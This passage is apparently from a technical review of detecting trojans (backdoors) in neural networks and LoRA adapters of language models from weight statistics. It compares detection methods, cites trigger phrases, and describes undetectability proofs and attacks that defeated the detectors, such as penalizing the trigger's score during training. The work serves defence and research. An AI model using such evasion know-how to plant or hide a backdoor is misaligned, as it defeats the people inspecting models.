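The test therefore provides no evidence about new triggers or new hidden behaviours. Even for adapters of the same kind, it raised no false alarms on 50 clean ones, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

The training datasets may also be a confound. The researchers list the datasets used to train the clean adapters, but describe the trojaned ones only by trigger and poisoning rate. If the trojaned adapters were trained on fewer datasets, the detectors may have partly learned to recognize those datasets. The paper also doesn't report attack success rates, so it is unclear whether the trojans worked at the lowest poisoning rate.

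The researchers also measured how well each statistic separates the adapters on its own. The table shows AUCs averaged over the four matrices, with the direction chosen to give at least 0.5:

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of the largest singular value | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
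| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The best statistic differs between the families, and the layer also matters. On a combined measure of separability from 0 to 1, adapters scored 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. Changing the rank at layer 21 moved the score only between 0.61 and 0.79.

### One number for a whole adapter

Lelle's study from May 2026 needs only one number per adapter. The adapters belong to Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and judge whether a prompt is trying to manipulate a language model. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", makes them label malicious prompts as harmless. Each adapter changes seven matrices in each of 28 layers, or 196 modules. For every module, Lelle computes

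n = ‖BA‖ / √(d_in · d_out)

where ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm, and then takes the standard deviation of the 196 values of n. This spread is high if fine-tuning changed some modules much more than others. Computing it takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

The spread was between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) for four clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 for 30 trojaned ones, so a threshold of 1.052 separated the two groups perfectly. All the adapters trained for 200 steps, so training length can't explain the difference. On average, the poisoned data made updates about 2–3% larger in the MLP matrices but only about 0.4–1.4% larger in the attention matrices. Updates in the gate matrices were already the largest and grew the most, which helps explain why the spread increased.

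The threshold is much less certain than the perfect separation suggests. Lelle describes the gap between the groups as an order of magnitude relative to the variation among clean adapters, but the reported ranges show a gap of only about a third of that variation. Because the threshold is the highest of four clean values, a fifth clean adapter from the same distribution would have a one in five chance of exceeding it.

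The two adapter studies found different statistics useful. Norms were among the weakest features for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, while Lelle's best features were all based on norms. In Lelle's study, measures of how strongly the largest singular values dominate had AUCs of only 0.52–0.64. The training data may explain much of this difference. Lelle's adapters all learned the same task from almost the same examples, so a small increase in the norm stood out. The clean adapters in the other study came from eight datasets, so their norms probably varied for reasons unrelated to trojans. Adapters on a public website vary at least as much, so Lelle's norm-based features would probably do worse there.

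### From 1.5 to 7 billion weights

Khilar cites the fall in the AUC of Lelle's statistic, from 1.00 to 0.65, as evidence that weight-based detection gets worse with scale. The larger model was Qwen 2.5 7B, for which Lelle trained four clean and 19 trojaned adapters. The spreads below are again in units of 0.0001:

| | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Range for clean adapters | 1.024–1.052 | 0.578–0.632 |
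| Range for trojaned adapters | 1.062–1.119 | 0.573–0.642 |
| Average increase from poisoning | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

All the adapters for the 7-billion-weight model fall far below the old threshold of 1.052, so it would miss every trojan. A new threshold would not help, because the trojaned and clean adapters overlap too much. Lelle tried 19 statistics on the larger model. The best had an AUC of 0.70 and caught only nine of the 19 trojaned adapters without flagging a clean one.

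In the larger model, trojans often failed in adapters trained on only three or five poisoned examples, but these weak trojans don't explain the result. Adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had the same average spread as clean adapters, even though their trojans worked on 96% of triggered inputs. The smaller model learned the trojan less easily, and its trojans worked on only 31% of triggered inputs with 15 poisoned examples, but the spread differed more between its trojaned and clean adapters.

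A test on Llama 3.2 1B shows that factors other than model size also matter. The spread had an AUC of just 0.56 on this model, even though it is smaller than either Qwen model, while the mean of the normalized norms had an AUC of 1.00. The test used only three clean and three trojaned adapters. A statistic unrelated to trojans would separate such small groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time, so one or two of the 19 candidate statistics could do so by chance.

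Other evidence suggests that adapters of large models still contain useful traces of trojans. *PEFTGuard* (2024) trained a classifier on adapter weights instead of summary statistics, and it was 98% to 100% accurate on adapters of Llama-2-7B. The trojans and training data differed from Lelle's, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the accuracy suggests that the failure at 7 billion weights may come from reducing an adapter to one number, at least when the inspector has labelled adapters to learn from.

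### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Khilar's method, from November 2026, uses the weight difference to look for the trigger itself. The test models answer questions about capital cities, some of which include a wrong suggestion from the user. A clean model gives the correct answer, but a trojaned model agrees with the user when the prompt starts with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

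Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a token, the matrices that receive information about it should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. Khilar measures this with

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where k is a token, x(k) is the vector that a layer receives when it reads that token, and ΔW is the difference between the suspect's matrix and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model. The average covers either the attention or the MLP input matrices of one layer. Khilar obtains x(k) by running the trusted base model on five neutral sentence openings followed by the token, so the suspect model never runs.

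The raw scores are almost useless. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their rankings of the vocabulary had a correlation of 0.78. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning because of how the base model represents them. Khilar therefore computes the same score for pairs of clean models and standardizes each token:

z(k) = (s(k) − mean clean score for k) / standard deviation of clean scores for k

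Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 1, while "ledger" scores 3 and averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. "The" has the higher raw score, but its standardized score is only 1, compared with 10 for "ledger". In one comparison, ranking by standardized scores identified the trigger in all three models, while ranking by raw scores identified it in none. Five clean models and a separate reference are enough, and the clean models don't need to share the suspect's task.

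Khilar takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the top token made up of three or more letters and nothing else. This token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojaned models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the statistic before creating these triggers, so this result is better evidence than a score on the development models. However, the 14 models cover only six different phrases, and the largest model in the main tests had about 500 million weights.

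The highest z is also the general trojan score. It produced two false alarms among six clean models, and both disappeared after rescaling. Attackers who knew the method defeated it, for example by penalizing the trigger's score during training, which left the trojan fully effective.

Bulut's method also relates weight differences to words, but it looks for the hidden output instead of the trigger. It uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output. A script compares these directions with the model's output vector for each token and lists the best-matching tokens that rarely appear for clean fine-tunes. A second table shows which tokens the last layer's change makes more likely after each word in a set of example answers. In one row, the change made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", which happened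 in none of 22 clean fine-tunes. This exposed the trojan, since the correct web addresses ended in ".test".

The larger language model had flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models from these tables. It flagged none after Bulut removed the rows that showed the trojan, but still flagged 41 after Bulut removed the same number of other rows, so its judgments depended on the relevant evidence. A short script with fixed rules read the tables about as well. The method found 14 of 16 trojans that used a different false ending, ".localhost", but none of 12 that changed a single character in the address.

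The reviewer also missed all 48 trojaned LoRA adapters when given tables built from the weights. It flagged 41 of them when shown how the base and fine-tuned models' outputs differed on six example tasks.

Petrowitsch and colleagues improved this kind of reading by using the base model to estimate how later layers transform each direction before it reaches the output. Their method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. They knew which word to look for, so this result measures how visible the trojans are, not how often an inspector would find them. It still shows that readable traces can remain in a model of 4 billion weights.

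### Correlates and mechanisms

A statistic can detect a trojan without measuring the weights that make the trojan work. Khilar reset every scanned weight to its base-model value, and the trojan still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. In another model, retraining the early layers on clean data destroyed the trojan, but the method still ranked part of the trigger first. Khilar therefore describes the statistical trace as a correlate of the trojan, not its mechanism.

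The trojan mechanism seems to be spread redundantly over several layers. No group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the trojan. When Khilar reset layers cumulatively from the start of the network, the trojan disappeared after 7, 9 and 15 layers had been reset in three models.

Lelle found a similar mismatch in an adapter. The gate matrices had the largest increase in norm, so they seemed the most likely location of the trojan. Lelle ran a trojaned adapter on 30 triggered prompts and replaced the output of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with the output from a clean adapter. Without any replacement, the trojan worked on 73% of the prompts. Replacing gate outputs lowered this to 10% at best, but replacing down outputs lowered it to 3%, although the down matrices had grown less. Replacing value outputs never lowered it below 47%. The experiment used only one clean and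 one trojaned adapter.

The spread statistic can also rise without a working trojan. Lelle's adapters with three, five and ten poisoned examples all exceeded the threshold, although attempts to plant trojans in them had failed. The adapter with ten poisoned examples had a higher spread than the average for adapters with 20, whose trojans worked about 73% of the time. The statistic seems to reflect the poisoned training data more directly than the resulting behaviour.

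As a stricter control, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model for each trojaned one, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. A phrase can therefore rank high simply because the model learned to recognize it during fine-tuning. An inspector still has to run the model to check whether the phrase changes its behaviour.

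Khilar's training data included decoy phrases with honest answers, which partly addresses this problem. For "Quartz ledger:", the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". But "ledger" appears in three of the six phrases and "tally" in only one, so the method may rank trigger words highly partly because the model saw them more often. An early test suggests that both exposure and the trojan affect the ranking. The trigger word "protocol" ranked between 1st and 5th in three trojaned models, 107th in a clean model that had apparently seen the same phrases, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean model.

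The training method also affects the statistics of weight changes. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, studied 38 adapters of Llama-3.2-3B, none with a planted trigger. Some had learned to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones. Statistics of the weight change BA separated these two groups perfectly, although the test set had only five adapters. In a pilot with six adapters, norms and largest singular values alone had an AUC of 0.28, compared with 1.00 for measures such as entropy.

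Paul then took a detector trained on these adapters and tested it on others built directly from differences in the model's activations, without any training. It rated all of these as less suspicious than every adapter trained on reversed preferences, for an AUC of 0.00. This shows that a detector can perform perfectly on adapters made one way and rank adapters made another way in exactly the wrong order, although the case is extreme because the new adapters made the model produce incoherent text.

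### Without a reference model

A LoRA adapter contains the weight difference, so the inspector can compute its norms and singular values without the base model. The inspector still needs clean adapters for the same base model to learn which values are normal. If the publisher has merged the adapter into the full model, the inspector can't recover the weight difference without the original weights.

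Sometimes the publisher doesn't name the base model, but the inspector can probably identify it if it is public. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the true base model should be far closer to the suspect than any other candidate. If the base model is private, a clean fine-tune of it could replace it in the subtraction, as in Khilar's method. That method would still need a model to run on the vocabulary. The clean fine-tune might be close enough to the base model to serve here too, though Khilar did not test this.

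An inspector with no related model has to use the full weights, where the changes from fine-tuning are hard to see. Huster and colleagues' detector did worse on some rounds without subtraction, even though it had labelled models to learn from. Khilar reports that the method in *Watch the Weights* (2025), which uses weight differences to flag inputs while the model runs, was also less consistent without the base model. The AI agent in *TrojanMaxxing* succeeded without the original models, but the trojans it was tested on were unusually concentrated.

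A reference model helps only if it is clean. If the base model already contains a trojan and fine-tuning leaves the relevant weights mostly unchanged, subtracting the base weights removes almost all trace of it. The fine-tuned model can then have a normal weight difference and still respond to the trigger.

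## What weight statistics reveal about a model's function

A trojan is a behavior of the model, so weight statistics can help detect one only if they are related to how the model behaves. Researchers have studied this relationship most thoroughly for accuracy, which is easy to measure and varies widely between networks.

### Predicting accuracy

Unterthiner and colleagues used one small network architecture in their main experiments. It had three convolutional layers of 16 filters each and a fully connected final layer. They trained it about 30,000 times on each of four sets of small images: digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10. For each of the roughly 120,000 runs, they drew a new random combination of settings, such as the optimizer, learning rate, initialization and fraction of the training data used.

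They fitted predictors to half of the networks for each dataset and tested them on the other half. Predictors that used the 56 layer statistics beat those that used the full list of parameters on all four datasets, with an R² of 0.984 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.986 and 0.993 on the others. This is surprising, because the full list contains everything needed to compute the statistics. The researchers suggest that their predictors could not learn to sort thousands of weights, which is necessary to find a quantile, and that a predictor with fewer inputs needs fewer examples.

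Some of the task was easy because many of the networks had learned almost nothing. On three of the datasets, the most common accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. A single number could sometimes identify these failures. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with the Adam or RMSProp optimizer, one group stayed near chance. The largest final-layer bias was below 0.1 in every network in that group and above 0.1 in all the others. Since all the biases started at zero, this number shows whether training changed the final layer much, but not which images the network recognizes.

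### Transfer to other networks

A predictor fitted to networks for one dataset could also rank networks for another. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. If there are no ties, the share of network pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. Across datasets, τ was between 0.60 and 0.80, so the predictors ordered 80–90% of pairs correctly, compared with about 93–97% within a dataset.

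The predicted accuracies themselves transferred less well. Most of the digit networks were more than 60% accurate, but the best CIFAR-10 network reached only 56%, so a predictor fitted to one collection could be far off on the other. A trojan detector can fail in the same way if it has a good AUC but its threshold is useless.

A harder test used 216 ResNets of three widths, trained on colour images. The predictor was trained on the small CIFAR-10 networks and used only 14 statistics of the final layer, which every architecture has. It ordered about 64%, 80% and 66% of ResNet pairs correctly for the three widths, which is better than guessing but weak for two of them. Its predictions matched the ResNets' training accuracy better than their test accuracy. The small networks hardly overfitted, so the predictor could not learn the difference between the two from them.

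### Training settings as an explanation

Much of the predictability may come from differences in training settings. A predictor given only the seven settings of each CIFAR-10 run, and none of the weights, had an R² of 0.934. Training settings also affect the weights, so a predictor could infer a network's settings from its weight statistics and then estimate its performance from how networks with those settings usually perform.

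This is probably not the whole explanation, since predictions from the layer statistics had only about a quarter of the squared error of predictions from the settings. The weights also reflect the random initialization, which the settings do not. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because the settings mattered mainly in combination (the learning rate alone had an R² of 0.015), and a predictor may struggle to learn those combinations.

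Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, separated the two influences more cleanly. They trained 50,360 image classifiers, saving each one after every epoch, or pass through the training data. Some groups contain 1,000 networks that differ only in their random seed, while others also vary the settings. The researchers used linear models to predict several properties from layer-by-layer quantiles, including the generalization gap, which is the difference between training and test accuracy. These are some of the R² scores:

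| Networks | What varied | Accuracy | Epoch | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, digits | Seed | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.688 |
| Small, digits | Seed and settings | 0.694 | 0.143 | 0.137 |
| Small, CIFAR-10 | Seed | 0.960 | 0.911 | 0.902 |
| Small, CIFAR-10 | Seed and settings | 0.880 | 0.342 | 0.405 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Seed | 0.968 | 0.996 | 0.767 |

Differences in settings cannot explain the high scores in the seed-only groups, because the networks in each group share the same settings. The finished networks in these groups were also almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points for the digit networks and 0.2 for the ResNets. The scores for predicting accuracy therefore seem to come mainly from telling early checkpoints from late ones. During training, the weights move away from their starting values and accuracy rises, so a statistic that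 tracks training progress also predicts accuracy. When the settings vary, networks learn at different speeds and the epoch becomes much harder to predict.

The statistics could also be used to predict the settings themselves. In the groups with new seeds and varied settings, a network's initialization method was predicted correctly in 51–94% of cases and its activation function in 66–83%. There were four options for each, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. An accuracy predictor can use this information, just as a trojan detector can use a difference in training between its clean and trojaned examples.

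Repeated seeds can also inflate a score. Predicting the digit networks' accuracy from the full list of weights gave an R² of 0.665 when the same ten seeds recurred throughout the collection. With new seeds for every run, the R² was −0.112, worse than always guessing the average. The layer statistics gave about 0.70 in both cases. Unterthiner and colleagues had avoided this problem by using each combination of settings only once, because otherwise nearly identical networks could end up in both the training and the test half.

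### Larger networks and learned features

Simple weight statistics have remained a strong baseline for more elaborate methods. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) introduced SANE, a neural network that learns to compress the weights of other networks into short vectors. On ResNet-18s with about 12 million weights, trained on Tiny ImageNet, the statistics predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.802 and SANE with 0.795. For the generalization gap, the R² values were 0.704 and 0.699. On small CIFAR-10 networks, the statistics were clearly better at predicting accuracy, with an R² of 0.965 against 0.885 for SANE.

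In *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) used weight statistics and SANE features to predict how accurate partly trained networks would become. The statistics had the lower error in six of nine collections when predicting accuracy five epochs ahead, but SANE had the lower error in six when predicting final accuracy.

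They then used the predictions to decide which training runs to stop early. In the three collections of ResNets and vision transformers, stopping the runs with the lowest current accuracy often eliminated the best network, and the best one left was on average 6.4 percentage points less accurate. Predicting final accuracy from each run's accuracy and loss history reduced this gap to 0.5 points, and predicting it from weight statistics alone reduced it to about 0.2. The gap was 1.9 points with the best SANE-based method.

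In one of the ResNet collections, the weight statistics identified the best networks almost perfectly. However, the ResNets differed in width, which affects both accuracy and the scale of the weights, so the statistics may only have reflected each network's width. Städeli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend a comparison with a predictor that is given the configuration directly. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the statistics reveal about a network's performance beyond what its configuration already predicts.

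### The same statistics with the opposite function

Two networks with identical weight statistics can do opposite things. Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output. The neurons have input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output weights 1 and −1, and there are no biases. The network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)

where φ is ReLU. Swapping the two rows of input weights, but not the output weights, gives

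g(x₁, x₂) = φ(x₂) − φ(x₁) = −f(x₁, x₂)

For the input (3, 1), the output changes from 2 to −2. If a positive output means "malicious" and a negative one "harmless", the new network reverses every decision, and 95% accuracy becomes 5%. The input tensor still contains two ones and two zeros, and the output tensor still contains 1 and −1, so the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and histogram of each tensor are unchanged. The singular values are also unchanged, and both are 1 for the input matrix. Any predictor that uses only these features must therefore give both networks the same score. Swapping the output weights too would restore the original function, because the full change would then be a permutation of the hidden units.

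The same reasoning applies to triggers. Suppose a trojaned image classifier has a fully connected first layer, and its trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner. Giving each pixel the first-layer weights of its left-right mirror pixel makes the network classify every image as it previously classified the image's reflection, so the trigger now works in the bottom left corner. Swapping two rows of the final layer, along with their biases, can change the target class. Neither change affects a statistic or histogram of a whole tensor.

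Unterthiner and colleagues also tested how much a predictor given all the weights depended on their order. Permuting the parameters within the convolutional layers changed the predicted accuracy by less than 0.05 on average, although shuffling a layer's weights would normally ruin a working network. Permuting those within the final layer caused a larger average change of 0.06. The predictor had evidently learned patterns common in accurate networks, rather than how to work out what a particular set of weights computes.

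Weights kept in their original positions can reveal more about what a network has learned, at least if the networks started from the same model. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) trained two groups of 500 small ResNets, each network on 25 classes chosen at random from the same 50. They then used a linear classifier to identify the chosen classes from the weights. It was 84.4% accurate when all the networks started from one model that had been trained on other classes for a single epoch. When each network started from its own random weights, accuracy was 50.2%, about the same as guessing.

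The classifier's accuracy on one family of networks fell from 84.4% to 72.4% as the researchers added examples from three other families, which had different starting points. They also found that most public models belong to a few large families, and that 20 families cover half of the roughly 250,000 models they examined. This concentration favours methods that read each weight at its position in the network. Whole-tensor statistics would probably reveal little about which classes a network recognizes, because there is no obvious reason for networks that recognize different sets of 25 classes to have different histograms.

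### The same function with different statistics

Networks that behave identically can also have very different statistics. A neuron with input weight 2 and output weight 3 contributes 3φ(2x) to the output. With weights of 0.2 and 30, it contributes 30φ(0.2x). Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so both expressions equal 6φ(x). If the neuron has a bias, it must shrink along with the input weight.

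The network behaves as it did before on every input, but its largest output weight has risen from 3 to 30. In a layer whose other weights lie between −0.3 and 0.3, a weight of 30 would dominate the maximum, the standard deviation and the kurtosis.

Training makes some of these equivalent versions much more likely than others. Developers often add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 13 for the weights 2 and 3, but about 900 for 0.2 and 30, so networks trained with this penalty tend not to have such unbalanced weights. This helps explain why the size of the weights can be informative within a population of networks, even though it does not determine what any one network does.

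Unterthiner and colleagues describe a similar symmetry for whole networks. They state that multiplying all the parameters of a ReLU network by a positive number does not change its accuracy. This is exact only if the network has no biases. Doubling everything in a network with one hidden layer changes its output from

W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

to

4W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + 2b₂

The final bias now has half as much influence relative to the other term, which can change the class with the highest score.

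In their scaling test, multiplying the parameters by 2, 10 or 100 changed the predicted accuracy by less than 0.05 on average, while multiplying them by 0.1 or 0.001 changed it by more than 0.11. In a four-layer network, a factor of 0.1 makes the final biases 1,000 times as influential relative to the signal from the image, so the network may give almost the same answer for every image. The larger change in predicted accuracy could therefore be partly correct, and it does not show that the predictor missed a real symmetry.

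### Why a detector can still work

These examples show that no formula can determine what an arbitrary network does from whole-tensor statistics. A trojan detector has an easier task because it only has to classify trained networks, and it only needs the statistics to be distributed differently in clean and trojaned ones. An accuracy predictor would err on the network with swapped rows, but training on correct labels is very unlikely to produce that network.

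Suppose the maximum weight in one layer exceeds 0.8 in 60% of trojaned models and 10% of clean ones. If half of all models are trojaned, 86% of those above 0.8 have a trojan. An inspector can use this correlation without knowing what causes it or whether the largest weight has anything to do with the trigger. Khilar's method could likewise find a trojan from weights that barely affected the hidden behaviour. The 86% figure may be different for models trained with another recipe.

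A detector based on weight statistics usually returns only a score, not the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The row-sum test and Khilar's method reveal more because they use parts of a model whose order is fixed, namely the classes in the final layer and the words in the vocabulary.

An inspector can measure a network's accuracy directly. Unterthiner and colleagues note that testing a network on some held-out images would probably predict its accuracy very well, but they did not do this because they wanted to learn about the structure of the weights. An inspector looking for a trojan has no such direct test, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger.

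### What the undetectability theorems prove

The correlation that a detector needs does not always exist. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases an attacker can plant a trojan that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. They consider a customer who hires an untrusted company to train a two-class classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. This change is the trigger, and it differs for each input.

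They call such a trojan white-box undetectable if, for every test D that runs in polynomial time,

|P(D flags a trojaned model) − P(D flags a clean model)| ≤ ε

where ε becomes negligibly small as the problem grows. The test may examine the architecture, all the weights and the training data.

Computing a histogram and passing it to a classifier is also a test on the weights, so the inequality applies if the whole procedure is efficient. At any threshold, its detection rate can then exceed its false-alarm rate by at most ε, so its AUC can be at most 0.5 + ε. The same condition and limit apply to tests that use singular values or sorted weights, and to detectors trained on labelled models. A histogram test's failure to find a trojan does not show that the trojan is undetectable, because another efficient test might find it.

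The proof covers two types of network, both much simpler than those in most detection experiments. One applies a simple classifier to random Fourier features, which are computed from the input using randomly chosen waves. The other has a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. In both, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but tampers with the algorithm's random numbers.

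The proof also relies on an unproven assumption for each type of model. For random Fourier features, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no efficient solution. For the ReLU networks, it assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, which is a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a weaker result that applies to any classifier. Without the key, no efficient test limited to querying the original and trojaned models can find an input on which they differ. This result does not limit weight analysis, because it does not address whether the weights look normal. The researchers conclude more broadly that detecting trojans in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. This is fair for tests that must work against every attacker, but their white-box proof does not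 cover deep networks trained in the usual way.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the white-box result by proving a stronger form of undetectability for a large class of deep feedforward networks. They show that the clean and trojaned models are so close in total variation distance that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess. Unlike a typical backdoor, this one lets the holder of a key find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, they prove that nobody else can find such inputs efficiently. According to Khilar, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the computational form of undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers.

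### Trojans planted through poisoned data

The attackers in these proofs control the weights or the random numbers used in training. Most trojans in detection experiments come from poisoned data, and these may be easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably be detectable, because earlier defences can find statistical traces of it.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues more formally that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can reconstruct the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. An attacker who poisons data labels some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary, and the model learns from these examples to apply the rule to new inputs. The defender can learn the same rule by running the same training procedure on their own examples. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker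 cannot plant it by poisoning data.

If the trojan fails on 10% of triggers and fires on 2% of ordinary inputs, the defender's copy will typically have similar error rates. It would misclassify about 6% of a set split evenly between triggers and ordinary inputs. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can influence the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the training data included 10,000 triggers. Accuracy is the average of the accuracy on triggers and the accuracy on ordinary inputs, so guessing scores 50%.

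| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum, divided by 1,024, leaves a remainder of at least 512 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

For the weighted sum, the attacker's models were 82–87% accurate on their own training examples, so they had memorized many of the answers without learning the rule. Kaneko also tested three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words as triggers. The attacker's models were 79–90% accurate on new inputs, and the defender's reconstructions were 80–88% accurate.

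The argument has limited relevance to weight statistics. Kaneko stresses that it concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a trojan exists. A rule could be easy to learn from examples and still leave no visible trace in a histogram. The defender also needs labelled triggers, which an inspector with only a model file does not have. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained examples through trigger inversion, which worked well when the trigger was one or two pieces of text but usually failed when it required ten pieces to appear together.

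The argument also assumes that the secret rule affects training only through the labels, so it does not cover an attacker who designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key or edits the weights directly.

Khilar describes the success of its trigger-finding method as an example of Kaneko's claim. The connection is loose because the method works without labelled triggers, which Kaneko's argument would not predict. The method's success is better seen as separate evidence that some poisoned models have readable weights. ICSI's high AUCs on several TrojAI rounds are also evidence that poisoning can leave traces in weight statistics.
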